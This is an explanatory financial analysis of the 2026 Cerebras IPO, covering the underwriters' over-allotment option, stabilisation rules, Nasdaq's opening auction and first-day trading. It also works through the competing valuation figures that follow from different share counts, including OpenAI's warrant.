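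Neither SoFi nor Robinhood was among the Cerebras underwriters. Robinhood's *About IPO Access* explains that customers pay the offer price with no added fee, but that Robinhood can offer only IPOs in which it participates. Its customers may still have received shares, because the underwriters could also sell to other dealers, which Cerebras did not name.

Most individuals outside the United States could not buy shares in the offering. In each country of the European Economic Area, for example, the banks could offer shares to qualified investors, such as large funds, but generally to fewer than 150 other people or organisations. Canada, Brazil and Australia also limited the sale largely to professional or wealthy investors. Individuals who could not take part probably had to wait until Thursday and buy shares on the exchange.

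## Using the underwriters' option on 4.5 million more shares

On the evening of 13 May the banks could promise investors more than the 30 million shares they had agreed to buy from Cerebras, because they held a 30-day option to buy another 4.5 million at $180.6525 each. Bankers call this an over-allotment option, or a greenshoe, after the Green Shoe Manufacturing Company, the first to grant one. The banks had used the whole option by the time the sale closed on Friday 15 May, so the IPO sold 34.5 million shares for about $6.38 billion, as Cerebras (2026) announced that day.

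The option raised $832.5 million of that total. It also lets the banks buy shares to support a weak stock without taking the risk of owning them.

### Selling shares the banks do not yet own

The banks first sell investors 34.5 million shares at $185 each, although they have a firm agreement to buy only 30 million. They then owe investors 4.5 million shares that they do not own, which is called a short position. Investors pay them $832.5 million for those shares. To deliver them, the banks can buy shares from Cerebras at $180.6525 each or on the stock market at the current price.

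Buying the extra shares from Cerebras costs the banks $812.9 million and leaves them with $19.6 million, their usual fee on those shares. The table compares this with buying the shares in the market.

| Market price | Cost of 4.5 million shares in the market | Banks' gain or loss if they buy in the market | Banks' gain if they buy from Cerebras | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150.00 | $675.0 million | +$157.5 million | +$19.6 million | Market |
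| $170.00 | $765.0 million | +$67.5 million | +$19.6 million | Market |
| $183.00 | $823.5 million | +$9.0 million | +$19.6 million | Cerebras |
| $311.07 | $1,399.8 million | −$567.3 million | +$19.6 million | Cerebras |

Buying the 4.5 million shares in the market at the first day's closing price of $311.07 would have cost the banks about $587 million more than they paid Cerebras. If the market price had fallen below the $180.65 a share they paid Cerebras, the banks would have had reason to buy in the market instead. Cerebras would then have issued no extra shares, and investors other than the banks would have ended up with 30 million shares instead of 34.5 million.

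The option protected the banks from a very large loss on 4.5 million shares they had already sold at $185. It let them buy those shares at $180.65 when the stock was worth $311.07, but the $587 million difference was not profit, because the shares were already sold. Under the prospectus, the banks could use the option "solely for the purpose of covering over-allotments", so they could not wait for the stock to rise, buy shares at $180.65 and sell them at the new price.

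Federal trading rules also discourage banks from taking more shares than they owe. The rules restrict an underwriter's own purchases of the stock until it finishes distributing the offering. According to *Preliminary note; definitions* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, an underwriter has not finished its part if the banks use the option for more shares than they are short at the time.

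### Covered and naked short positions

Cerebras calls a short position "covered" if it is no larger than the number of shares available under the option. With a covered position of 4.5 million shares, the banks never have to pay more than $180.6525 per share to close it, however high the stock goes.

The banks may also sell more than 34.5 million shares. The option does not cover the excess, which is a naked short position, so they must buy those shares at the market price, however high. If they had sold one million excess shares at $185 and bought them back at $311.07, they would have lost $126 million, most of the $150 million they earned in fees on the IPO.

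The prospectus describes a naked short as more likely if the banks are worried about the price after the sale. A larger short position lets them buy more shares to support the stock. Orders were reported at more than 20 times the offering, so the Cerebras banks had little reason to create a naked short. Neither they nor the company has said whether they did.

### How the banks may support the price

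If the stock had opened at $185 and many investors had tried to sell at once, the banks could have bought up to 4.5 million shares to close their short position. They would have spent the $832.5 million they had collected for those shares and made nothing, whereas buying the shares from Cerebras would have earned them $19.6 million. Giving up that amount is a fairly cheap way to support a new stock, and the purchases would have absorbed 13% of the shares sold in the IPO.

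Normally, someone who sells a stock to the public and then buys it to hold up the price is manipulating the market. The SEC's Regulation M is meant to stop people with an interest in an offering from doing this, but its Rule 104 lets underwriters support the price within limits.

Regulation M distinguishes two kinds of purchase. Stabilising means bidding for or buying shares in order to peg, fix or maintain the price. A syndicate covering transaction is a purchase that reduces the banks' short position (the syndicate is the group of underwriters). Stabilising is subject to much stricter limits, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Stabilizing and other activities in connection with an offering* sets out:

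- The banks may stabilise only to prevent or slow a fall in the price.
- They may never bid above the offer price, so the ceiling for Cerebras was $185.
- Once the stock is trading, they may start no higher than the last independent trade, and in some conditions no higher than the best independent bid.
- They may raise their bid only as far as the highest bid from an independent buyer.
- They must tell the exchange in advance that the bid is a stabilising one.

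Together, these limits let the banks slow a fall in the share price but not bid it back up. If Cerebras had dropped to $170 and the best independent bid had been $169, the banks could not have placed a stabilising bid at the $185 offer price.

The price limits do not apply to covering transactions. The banks must notify the body that oversees the stock's main market before they start covering, but they need not tell other investors. A bank with a short position therefore has little reason to post an official stabilising bid, since it can cover the position by buying the same shares with fewer restrictions and less publicity.

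In 2004 the SEC proposed making banks label their covering bids, so that other investors could see who was buying, and asked whether it should also limit the bids' price. As of August 2026, Rule 104 contained neither requirement. The general laws against fraud and manipulation still apply to these purchases.

The SEC also proposed banning penalty bids, which remain legal. Under a penalty bid, the lead bank takes back another firm's selling commission when that firm's customers quickly sell their IPO shares and the syndicate buys them. The SEC understood that banks used them rarely, and mostly in offerings with weak demand. It objected that they discouraged selling in a way hidden from the market, and that firms often passed the penalty on to salespeople serving individuals but not to those serving institutions. If the Cerebras banks bought no shares in the market, they could not have applied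 a penalty bid.

### Whether the banks want to support the price

A short position lets the banks support the stock, but it also gives them a reason to let it fall, because they make more money the less they pay to buy back the 4.5 million shares. If Cerebras shares had fallen below about $156, the banks could have made more by closing the short position in the market than they earned from their $130.4 million fee on the first 30 million shares.

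The prospectus doesn't require the underwriters to step in earlier, and it lets them stop supporting the price at any time. Their main reason to support it is to keep Cerebras and the funds that bought at $185 as customers.

### The closing and the final totals

In Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), which accompanied the first price range, the underwriters' option covered 4.2 million shares on an offering of 28 million. It grew to 4.5 million when the offering grew to 30 million. Both are exactly 15% of the offering, the most FINRA allows. The value of the shares under option rose much faster, from $504 million at the first midpoint of $120 to $832.5 million at $185.

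Each underwriter had to take about the same percentage of the extra shares as it did of the original ones, so Morgan Stanley's portion was about 1.5 million shares.

| | Without the option | With the option used in full |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | 30,000,000 | 34,500,000 |
| Gross proceeds | $5,550,000,000 | $6,382,500,000 |
| Underwriters' fee | $130,425,000 | $149,988,750 |
| Proceeds after the fee | $5,419,575,000 | $6,232,511,250 |
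| Estimated proceeds after other expenses | $5,408.5 million | $6,221.4 million |
| Total shares in the company | 215.1 million | 219.6 million |

Cerebras (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that it received $6,232.5 million from the IPO after the underwriters' fee, which confirms the right-hand column.

Sources still give two different totals for the amount raised. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems prices upsized IPO at $185* (2026), published on the evening of 13 May, gives $5.6 billion, which was right for the 30 million shares sold at that point. *Cerebras Systems $6.4 billion IPO*, from the underwriters' law firm, Davis Polk, uses the later total. EconoTimes' *Cerebras’ May IPO Raised More Than $5.5 Billion at $185 a Share* (2026) was still using the earlier one on 4 December. "More than $5.5 billion" is true, but it leaves out $832.5 million that Cerebras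 had raised by 15 May.

Before the final price was set, MT Newswires reported a maximum of $5.52 billion. That is only $30 million less than $5.55 billion, but unlike the $5.55 billion, it included the option. On the same number of shares, the higher final price brought in $862.5 million more.

### Who gained from the extra shares

Cerebras received another $812.9 million from the option without having to find new investors or hold more meetings. The option also raised the company's tangible assets less its debts from $29.51 to $32.60 a share, because the new shares sold for far more than $29.51 each. The existing holders' stake fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

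But Cerebras had no say in whether the banks used the option, and the terms favoured the banks. The company would get no extra money if the stock fell, and would have to sell at the IPO price if it rose. At the first day's close, the 4.5 million shares were worth $1.4 billion, which put the investors who had received them at $185 ahead by $567 million. Without the option, Cerebras could have tried to sell these shares later at a higher price, but it had agreed with the banks not to sell more stock for up to 180 days, with some exceptions.

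The banks earned $19.6 million from the option and had 15% more shares to give their clients on a night when they had to turn down most orders. For investors who bought at $185, this also meant that the banks might buy heavily if the stock fell in early trading. The option offered very little to those who bought on the exchange. Someone who paid $350 at the opening would have lost 47% by the time the stock fell to $185, the highest price at which the banks could legally bid to stabilise it.

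### Price support after 15 May

The banks had until 12 June to decide whether to use the option, but with the stock far above $185, they had little to gain by waiting. They had to deliver all 34.5 million shares on 15 May, and if they had not yet bought the last 4.5 million, they would probably have had to borrow them. Most of the company's other shares were under lock-up, so there may have been few to borrow. Using the option also closed the banks' short position, which removed one obstacle to finishing their part in the offering and returning to ordinary trading in the stock.

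Once the banks had used the option in full, they no longer had a cheap way to support Cerebras's share price. They would have had to spend their own money on shares they did not need, and they would have lost money if the price kept falling. A naked short position would have given them another reason to buy, but only until they had closed it.

Buyers probably lost little from the early decision. On the morning of 4 June, eight days before the option would have expired, the stock traded at $210.28, according to FinancialContent's *Cerebras Systems Inc* (2026). That was almost a third below its first close but still above the $185 limit for stabilising. The banks could legally have bought at that price to cover a short position, but 4.5 million shares would have cost them $133 million more than Cerebras charged. Rooprai and Cherney (2026) reported for Reuters in *Cerebras shares plummet 16%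 after results fail to impress investors* that the shares were still more than 41% above the offer price on 12 August. The stock closed near $100 on 30 November, more than five months after the option would have expired.

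## Opening at $350 and trading through the first day

Cerebras began trading on Nasdaq on Thursday 14 May at $350, a price set by auction and 89% above the offer price. The stock then rose to about $386, fell to around $300 by early afternoon and closed at $311.07.

Nasdaq's opening auction fills as many orders as it can at a single price. Without it, and with no previous close to guide traders, the first price would have depended on which two orders happened to meet first. One buyer might have paid $400 and the next $250.

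### How Nasdaq finds the first price

Brokers can submit orders for a new stock from 4:00 a.m. New York time, but trading starts no earlier than 10:00, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2017). Buyers and sellers can set a price limit or place a market order, which accepts whatever price the auction produces.

Shortly before the planned opening, Nasdaq begins a ten-minute display-only period. It publishes an indicative price, which is the price the auction would produce if it took place at that moment. According to Nasdaq's fact sheet on these auctions, it updates this price every second, along with the number of shares that could trade and the number left without a match. Traders can still add or cancel orders, so a buyer who dislikes the price can drop out.

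A pre-launch period of no fixed length follows. It continues until the underwriter in charge of the opening tells Nasdaq that the stock is ready to trade. For Cerebras this was presumably Morgan Stanley, the lead bank. The final steps are:

1. Nasdaq calculates the current auction price and shows it to the bank.
2. The bank approves the opening or waits.
3. If the bank approves, Nasdaq checks that it can fill every market order.
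4. Nasdaq compares the actual auction price with the one the bank saw. If the two differ by more than a margin the bank chose beforehand, the stock stays closed and the pre-launch period continues.

The bank can affect the opening price through its timing, though it cannot choose the price. It generally waits until it thinks the expected orders have arrived and the price is stable. If the indicative price is climbing quickly, a delay gives investors who received IPO shares more time to notice and offer some for sale. The bank can also postpone the opening if Nasdaq agrees, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021).

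The auction price is the one at which the most shares can trade. Each row in the invented example below shows a price and counts the buyers who would pay at least that much and the sellers who would accept that much or less. Market orders count in every row.

| Auction price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
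| $320 | 800,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| $340 | 600,000 | 650,000 | 600,000 |
| $360 | 450,000 | 800,000 | 450,000 |
| $380 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |

The stock opens at $340, where 600,000 shares can trade. Everyone trades at that price, including a buyer who would have paid $380 and a seller who would have taken $300. Sellers offer 50,000 more shares at $340 than buyers want, so Nasdaq fills the earliest sell orders priced at exactly $340 first, and some of the later ones go unfilled.

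Market orders to buy can change the opening price a lot because they add to demand at every price. If people willing to pay any price ordered another 250,000 shares, total demand would be 700,000 shares at $360 and 850,000 at $340. The stock would then open at $360, because the most shares would trade at that price.

The price range and the offer price do not limit the opening auction price. In 2021, Nasdaq proposed such a limit for a different kind of listing, in which a company sells new shares directly in the opening auction. According to the SEC's description of the proposal, the stock could not start trading unless the auction price fell within the range in the company's registration statement. Under such a rule, Cerebras, whose range was $150–160, could not have opened at $350.

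### The opening on 14 May

The exact time of the first trade is uncertain. Gill (2026), in *Cerebras IPO Blew Past Every Estimate*, a report for the investing site Stocktwits, put it on Thursday morning. Nolan and Goldman (2026), in *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double*, reported for Fortune at 1:26 p.m. that the stock was more than 100% above the offer price, or above $370. Trading therefore began between 10:00 a.m. and 1:26 p.m., and a late-morning opening would fit both reports. Nolan and Goldman write that the stock rose more than 100% when trading opened, but it first traded at $350 and can only have passed $370 later.

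Morningstar and GamesBeat's *AI chip maker Cerebras Systems hits $95B valuation after IPO* both give the opening price but not the number of shares in that first trade, which would help show how much demand there was at $350. At that price, buyers would have committed $175 million in an opening trade of 500,000 shares and $3.5 billion in one of ten million.

| Time on 14 May (New York) | Price | Compared with $185 |
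|---|---|---|
| First trade, between 10:00 a.m. and 1:26 p.m. | $350 | +89% |
| Reported at 1:26 p.m. | Above $370 | More than +100% |
| Day's high, before 2:17 p.m. | About $386 | +109% |
| 2:17 p.m. | About $300 | +62% |
| Close, 4:00 p.m. | $311.07 | +68% |

### The volatility halt and the day's high

Nasdaq halted trading in Cerebras during the session because the price was moving too fast. US exchanges do this under a rule called limit up-limit down, which keeps a stock's trades within a band around its recent average price. For a newly listed stock at this price, the band extends 10% above and below that average.

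The reference price is normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. Just after a stock opens, the reference price is the opening price until the average has moved at least 1% away from it. If bids reach the top of the band and are not all filled or withdrawn within 15 seconds, Nasdaq stops trading for five minutes, then restarts it with another auction. The same rule applies to offers to sell at the bottom of the band.

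With a reference price of $350, the upper limit was $385. Parameter (2026), a financial news site, reported that the stock peaked at exactly $385 before the halt. This suggests buyers drove the price to the limit soon after the opening, before the average rose to $353.50 and moved the band.

But $385 may be a rounded form of $385.85, which Parameter gave as the day's high in another story. If the stock traded at $385.85 before the halt, the limit must already have risen to at least $388.85, and the match with $385 is a coincidence. The halt could also have come during a sharp fall from the peak, since the rule applies in both directions. Bloomberg Law reported that volatility caused the halt but not which way the price was moving. Nasdaq's record of when the halt began and the trades just before it would settle the question.

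Reports of the day's high differ by up to $1.34. Gill and GamesBeat gave $386, which could be a rounding of either $385.85 or the $386.34 reported by Converge Digest (2026), a technology news site. The two exact figures probably differ because they come from different data services, some of which cover only one exchange or leave out very small trades. Unless it is an error, $386.34 is the best figure for the high, since at least one trade must have taken place at that price.

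If the halt did come at $385, the trades at higher prices must have come after it, either in the auction that restarted trading or later. Buyers would have had the five-minute halt to think, and would then have pushed the stock up by little more than a dollar before it started to fall.

The stock had dropped 22% from its high by 2:17 p.m., when Gill reported it at around $300. It recovered about $11 by the close. These reports contain no news that might explain the fall. Perhaps most of the buyers willing to pay any price had bought in the opening auction or soon afterwards, and more investors who had paid $185 a share decided to sell once the price was far above $350.

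The high on 14 May was still the stock's record six months later. On 11 November, Cerebras closed about 74% below it, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026).

### How few shares could trade

Investors had bought 34.5 million shares in the IPO, including those sold under the underwriters' option. Employees could sell up to 2.5 million more from the first morning of trading. The float was therefore at most 37 million shares, about a sixth of the company's 219.6 million. Lock-ups kept almost all the rest off the market until later in the year.

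The number of shares available to trade was probably well below 37 million, because the banks tend to favour long-term holders when they allot shares. If those holders had 25 million shares and sold none, buyers on the exchange were competing for the other 12 million, or about 5% of the company.

A smaller supply raises the price even if demand stays the same. In the auction example, suppose sellers offer half as many shares at every price. They then offer 325,000 shares at $340 and 400,000 at $360, so the stock opens at $360. If the extra market orders for 250,000 shares also arrive, the price is at least $380.

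Even ordinary demand for Cerebras could overwhelm this supply. Investors had reportedly ordered at least 560 million shares at $115–125, which left orders for more than 525 million unfilled. Much of that was probably padding, and many of the funds would not have paid $350. But if they still wanted just 5% of the shares they had missed, they needed 26 million, about 70% of the float.

People who thought the stock was worth much less than $350 could do little to push the price down. To bet against a stock, a trader normally borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. There were probably few Cerebras shares to borrow, because most were under lock-up and the IPO investors were not due to receive theirs until Friday. The first-day price therefore mostly reflects the views of the keenest buyers.

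Converge Digest wrote that the first day's trading volume reflected strong demand but gave no figure. Morningstar and GamesBeat gave none either. Volume can exceed the float because traders can buy and sell the same shares many times in a day, so even a volume of 37 million shares would not have meant that every IPO investor had sold.

### Who bought and who sold

ARK, Cathie Wood's fund company, is the only large buyer identified by name. Two of its funds bought 105,616 Cerebras shares on Thursday and reduced their holdings in the chip companies TSMC and AMD, according to the Stocktwits article *CBRS Stock Surges 68% On Nasdaq Debut* (Malik, 2026). Malik valued the shares at $32.8 million "as of Wednesday's close", but Cerebras was not yet trading on Wednesday. The figure fits Thursday's closing price of $311.07.

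The price ARK paid is unknown. Its daily trade reports normally leave out shares received in an IPO, so it probably bought these on the exchange. If it bought at the opening price, it would have paid about $37 million and been down $4.1 million by the close. If it bought at the 2:17 p.m. price, it would have been up about $1.2 million by the close. ARK bought only about 0.3% of the float, so its purchases are weak evidence of who drove the price to $350.

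Reports disagree about who the other buyers were. Morningstar linked the jump to individual investors' enthusiasm, while Gill wrote that traders had underestimated institutional demand. Neither gave trading data as evidence. Both could be right, since large funds had most of the unfilled orders and most individuals had to wait for the exchange to open.

Stocktwits rated its users' mood about Cerebras at 100 out of 100, or "extremely bullish". The score measures what people post on the site, and one user quoted by Malik was impressed by how well the stock had held up but was still waiting to buy. Another user claimed that many people were short selling the stock, or betting that it would fall, and told them to buy back their shares. Malik gave no figures on short selling.

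No large seller has been identified. Most of the shares sold must have come from investors who had paid $185 the night before, from employees, or from people who had bought earlier the same day. The company's early backers were not among the sellers, because the offering consisted entirely of new shares and the lock-up kept them from selling on the exchange. Benchmark, which first invested in 2016, and Fabrica Ventures, which invested in 2022, told Morningstar that they had sold nothing in the IPO. Both also said they planned to keep their shares after the lock-up ended.

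### What unofficial markets had predicted

Some traders bet on the opening price before the stock began trading on Nasdaq. Hyperliquid, an online exchange used mainly by cryptocurrency traders, offered perpetual futures on Cerebras. These contracts gain or lose value as a price moves and have no expiry date. Buyers need no IPO allotment or brokerage account, but they do not own any shares.

A few hours before the opening, the contracts implied a price of about $277, roughly 50% above the offer price, according to Gill, who cited a post by Arthur Hayes, chief investment officer of Maelstrom. Hayes had used Hyperliquid to estimate where the stock would open.

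| | Actual price | Hyperliquid estimate of $277 was too low by |
|---|---|---|
| Opening price | $350.00 | $73.00, or 21% of the actual price |
| First close | $311.07 | $34.07, or 11% of the actual price |

The traders were right that the stock would open far above $185, but their estimate of about $277 was well below the $350 opening price. The estimate was closer to the first day's close, and closer still to the next day's. The stock closed that Friday at $279.72, less than $3 above the estimate, according to Particle.news' *Cerebras Shares Fall Back After Whirlwind IPO Debut*. The close match may be luck, since one stock is not enough to judge such a market.

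The contracts may have missed the opening price because their supply was not limited. Two traders can create a new contract whenever one wants to bet on a rise and the other on a fall, so pessimists can take part as easily as optimists. Buyers in the Nasdaq auction needed real shares, and few were for sale. The contracts could also have been wrong because few people were trading them.

Hayes posted after the banks had set the offer price, so his post does not show what price the contracts implied while Cerebras was negotiating on Wednesday evening. Even if the contracts were already trading at $277, the banks could not have assumed that they could sell 34.5 million shares at that price. A few traders can move the price of a thinly traded contract, but selling the whole offering at $277 would have required investors to spend $9.6 billion.

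### What each buyer had at the close

By Thursday evening, each investor's result depended almost entirely on when they had bought. The table shows the gain or loss on 100 shares held until the close, before trading costs and tax.

| Bought | Price paid per share | Cost of 100 shares | Gain or loss at $311.07 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the IPO | $185.00 | $18,500 | +$12,607 | +68% |
| Around 2:17 p.m. | About $300 | About $30,000 | About +$1,100 | +4% |
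| In the opening auction | $350.00 | $35,000 | −$3,893 | −11% |
| At the day's high | $386.34 | $38,634 | −$7,527 | −19% |

An individual who could not get IPO shares and placed a market order before the opening paid $350, almost twice what the funds had paid the night before. Someone with a limit order at $310 would have bought nothing in the opening auction, but the order would probably have been filled when the stock fell to around $300, leaving the buyer roughly even or slightly ahead at the end of the day.

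IPO investors who sold in the opening auction made $165 a share, while those who still had their shares at the close had a gain of $126.07. A fund with 100,000 shares gave up about $3.9 million by waiting until the end of the day. But a fund that sold at once could have received fewer shares in the bank's next popular IPO.

The stock rose another 6% to about $330 in overnight trading after the first close, according to Malik. By Friday's close, it had lost that gain and was 20% below its opening auction price.

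## Working out what the company was worth at each price

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. On 13 and 14 May, news organisations valued Cerebras at between $40 billion and $106.75 billion because they used different prices and counted different numbers of shares. The highest figure is 2.7 times the lowest. The rise in price from $185 to $350 accounts for a factor of 1.9, and the larger share count for a factor of 1.4.

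The Bloomberg story in The Star valued Cerebras at about $40 billion at $185 a share, or about $49 billion "fully diluted", which includes shares the company might issue later. Morningstar gave $56.4 billion at the same price. Reuters' *Cerebras shares skyrocket in debut as AI mania grips markets* (2026) gave $106.75 billion at the $350 opening price. At the close, Bloomberg Law reported $67 billion and GamesBeat $95 billion, while Analytics Insight's *Cerebras Stock Surges 68% as 2026’s Biggest IPO Draws Strong AI Demand* (2026) put the fully diluted value near $86 billion. Dividing each value by its share price gives the number of shares used to calculate it.

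| Published value | Source | Share price | Shares implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | The Star | $185.00 | 216 million |
| $49 billion | The Star | $185.00 | 265 million |
| $56.4 billion | Morningstar | $185.00 | 305 million |
| $67 billion | Bloomberg Law | $311.07 | 215 million |
| $86 billion | Analytics Insight | $311.07 | 276 million |
| $95 billion | GamesBeat | $311.07 | 305 million |
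| $106.75 billion | Reuters | $350.00 | 305 million |

Five of the seven figures fit one of two counts, about 215 million shares or about 305 million.

### The basic count

The smaller number, the basic count, covers only shares that exist. In the prospectus, Cerebras started with 57.9 million ordinary shares and added 124.7 million that private investors received when their preferred shares converted. Another 2.6 million went to employees whose stock awards vested with the IPO. The 30 million new shares brought the total to 215,110,345.

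That count gives a value of $39.8 billion at $185 a share and $66.9 billion at $311.07. With the underwriters' option, the total was 219,610,345 shares, worth $40.6 billion and $68.3 billion at those prices.

Bloomberg had used the same method earlier in the week. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Seeks $4.8 Billion in Upsized US IPO* (2026) valued the company at $34.4 billion at $160 a share, which matches the 215,228,541 shares that Cerebras (2026) listed in its 11 May filing. The final count was 118,196 lower because the company withheld more of its employees' newly vested shares to cover their taxes.

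Even as a count of existing shares, 219.6 million was slightly too low, because it started from the number at the end of 2025 and left out 3.7 million non-voting shares that Cerebras had issued since then. Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first quarterly report as a public company, gives 226.5 million shares on 17 June, about 3% more. Employees exercising options and receiving stock awards probably account for most of the remaining difference.

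### What the larger count adds

Cerebras had also promised shares to employees, its founders and some business partners. Some of these promises were warrants, which let the holder buy shares from the company at a set price. The table lists all the shares in the prospectus except those set aside for awards the company had not yet made.

| | Shares (millions) | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
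| Basic count, without the underwriters' option | 215.1 | Nothing |
| Employee stock options | 28.4 | Holders pay $4.97 a share on average |
| Stock awards outstanding at the end of 2025 | 10.4 | Employees stay long enough |
| Stock awards granted in 2026 | 5.3 | Employees stay long enough |
| Founders' performance awards | 9.0 | Market value reaches set levels |
| OpenAI's warrant | 33.4 | A loan, a market value or payments, and deliveries |
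| A second warrant | 2.7 | The holder meets conditions and pays $100 a share |
| Non-voting shares issued in 2026 | 3.7 | Nothing |
| Total | 308.0 | |

The total is 3 million shares higher than the 305 million implied by the press figures. Leaving out the second warrant brings it to 305.3 million, which gives values of $56.5 billion at $185, $95.0 billion at $311.07 and $106.85 billion at $350, all within about 0.2% of the published ones. The news organisations may have left out that warrant or started from slightly different numbers.

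Cerebras calculated that IPO buyers would own 9.9% of the company if all these promises turned into shares, compared with 13.9% on the basic count. But the 30 million shares they bought are 9.7% of 308 million, so Cerebras must have left some shares out of its total too. Excluding the non-voting shares it had already issued gives 9.9%.

These totals exclude the 4.5 million shares sold under the underwriters' option. With them, the largest possible count is 312.5 million shares, worth $57.8 billion at the offer price.

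### Why adding every share overstates the value

Employees would pay Cerebras about $141 million to exercise their 28.4 million options. Adding up all the promised shares ignores this money. Analysts usually account for it by assuming that the company uses it to buy back shares. At $185 a share, Cerebras could buy back about 760,000, so the options would add 27.6 million shares rather than 28.4 million.

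The correction is much larger for the second warrant. In a simple count, its 2.7 million shares are worth $499 million at $185 a share, but the holder would have to pay $270 million for them, so the warrant is worth at most $229 million if exercised at that price. The holder would not exercise it if the stock were below $100.

The bigger problem is that many of the shares may never be issued. At the time of the IPO, 29 million of OpenAI's shares and all 9 million of the founders' performance shares still depended on future events. Together they make up $7 billion of the fully diluted value at $185. OpenAI gets most of its shares only as Cerebras delivers computing capacity, which would bring in revenue. A simple count includes all of OpenAI's shares, even if investors doubt that every delivery will happen and have priced the stock accordingly.

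A more selective count includes the existing shares (with the underwriters' option and the non-voting shares), the options after buybacks, the ordinary stock awards and the first two parts of OpenAI's warrant. This comes to about 277 million shares, worth $51.2 billion at $185 and $86.1 billion at the first close. The count is still slightly high, because employees who leave early will forfeit some of their awards.

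### OpenAI's warrant and the $40 billion mark

OpenAI received its warrant in December 2025, along with the contract to buy computing capacity. It can buy up to 33,445,026 non-voting shares for $0.00001 each, or about $334 for all of them. At the offer price they would be worth $6.2 billion. Cerebras describes three sets of conditions:

- OpenAI earned the right to 4.5 million shares in January 2026, when Cerebras received its $1 billion loan.
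- It earns another 5.6 million when the market value of Cerebras exceeds $40 billion or when it has made certain payments under the contract, whichever comes first.
- It earns the remaining 23.4 million in stages, on agreed dates for delivering computing capacity.

OpenAI gets every share only if it buys 2 gigawatts of capacity in total. It had committed to 750 megawatts, so the last shares depend on orders it had not placed.

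At the $185 offer price, Cerebras was worth $205 million less than the $40 billion mark, based on the basic count of 215.1 million shares. Another 96 cents a share would have closed the gap. This might look like a reason for stopping at $185, since a price of $186 would have taken the company past the mark and helped OpenAI earn shares worth about $1 billion.

The warrant's test multiplies the average closing price on Nasdaq over 30 days, weighted by trading volume, by the total number of shares. That total covers every class, including non-voting shares, and the shares sold under the underwriters' option. There were about 223.3 million shares after the IPO, so an average price of just over $179 was enough to meet the test. Keeping the offer price at $185 would not have protected Cerebras from issuing the warrant shares, because the test doesn't use the offer price.

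The first day of trading counted towards the average only through its closing price of $311.07, so the $350 opening and the day's high had no direct effect. Heavy trading that day would have given its close more weight than the close of a quieter day. If the test requires a full 30 days of prices, the first day alone could not have met it. The earliest possible date was then 12 June if the warrant counts calendar days, or 26 June if it counts trading days.

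Cerebras very probably passed the test soon after that. Its first two closing prices were far above $179, and it was still trading at about $210 on 4 June. Counting these 5.6 million shares as OpenAI's is therefore reasonable, but the 23.4 million that depend on deliveries are much less certain.

### The founders' awards

In February 2026 the board granted performance awards to two founders. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, was awarded 5.7 million shares, and Sean Lie, the chief technology officer, was awarded 3.3 million. Each receives a third of his shares when the company's market value reaches $75 billion, another third at $150 billion and the rest at $250 billion. The awards cannot vest until six months after the IPO, and both men must remain in their jobs. They lose any shares they have not earned within nine years.

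The founders need a sustained rise because the test uses an average over 90 trading days. The first day's close of $311.07 could count for only one of those days, and it was too low to help. At that price, Cerebras was worth less than $70 billion, even counting every class of share.

Cerebras describes market value here as the closing price multiplied by the number of Class A shares, but OpenAI's test counts every class of share. After the IPO, most shares were Class B, which holders can convert to Class A. The table shows the average price needed to reach each level, using the numbers of shares on 17 June.

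| Market value needed | Price if every class counts (226.5 million shares) | Price if only Class A counts (92.1 million shares) |
|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $331 | $814 |
| $150 billion | $662 | $1,628 |
| $250 billion | $1,104 | $2,714 |

The narrow wording may be an accident, because when the board granted the awards, "Class A" was the name of the ordinary shares that became Class B in the IPO. If the narrow reading is right, the prices in the last column will fall as holders convert more shares.

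On either reading, the founders could not earn any of these shares at $185 unless the company issued many more shares. The $56.4 billion valuation at that price still appears to include all 9 million, worth $1.7 billion.

### Figures that do not fit

The $49 billion and $86 billion figures are the only two in the first table that fit neither of the main share counts. Both supposedly include stock awards, options and warrants, but the first implies 265 million shares and the second 276 million. The amount holders pay to exercise options and warrants explains less than 1 million shares of the difference.

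The $49 billion figure may include only the vested part of OpenAI's warrant, which covers 4.5 million shares. Adding those shares to the basic count, the employee options and the ordinary stock awards gives $48.8 billion at $185, but only $82 billion at the close, below the published $86 billion. The selective count of 277 million shares gives $86 billion, but so do several other combinations, so neither published figure can be traced to a particular list of shares.

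Another report seems to have switched share counts. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026) valued Cerebras at more than $100 billion early in the day and $67 billion at the close. The second valuation is at least a third lower than the first, but the closing price was only 11% below the opening price. The $67 billion figure uses the basic share count, which gives a value of about $83 billion even at the day's high.

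### Which figure to use

The basic share count is better for comparing Cerebras with other listed companies, as long as their values also leave out unissued shares. A fully diluted count, preferably one that separates shares likely to be issued from those that are unlikely to be, is more useful to investors who want to know how much of the company they may eventually own.

Comparing the IPO valuation with those from private funding rounds also requires a diluted share count, but comparing share prices is safer. Private investors paid $89.02 a share in the round that valued Cerebras at $23 billion, which implies about 258 million shares. The offer price was 2.1 times what they paid, but the $56.4 billion valuation was 2.5 times the earlier one because it counted more shares, including the 30 million sold in the IPO.

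Whichever count is used, the company was expensive compared with its 2025 revenue of $510 million.

| Share price | Basic value | Multiple of 2025 revenue | Fully diluted value (305 million shares) | Multiple of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $185.00 | $39.8 billion | 78 | $56.4 billion | 111 |
| $311.07 | $66.9 billion | 131 | $94.9 billion | 186 |
| $350.00 | $75.3 billion | 148 | $106.75 billion | 209 |

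These values include the cash raised in the IPO. Without the 30 million new shares, the basic value at $185 was $34.2 billion, or 67 times revenue.

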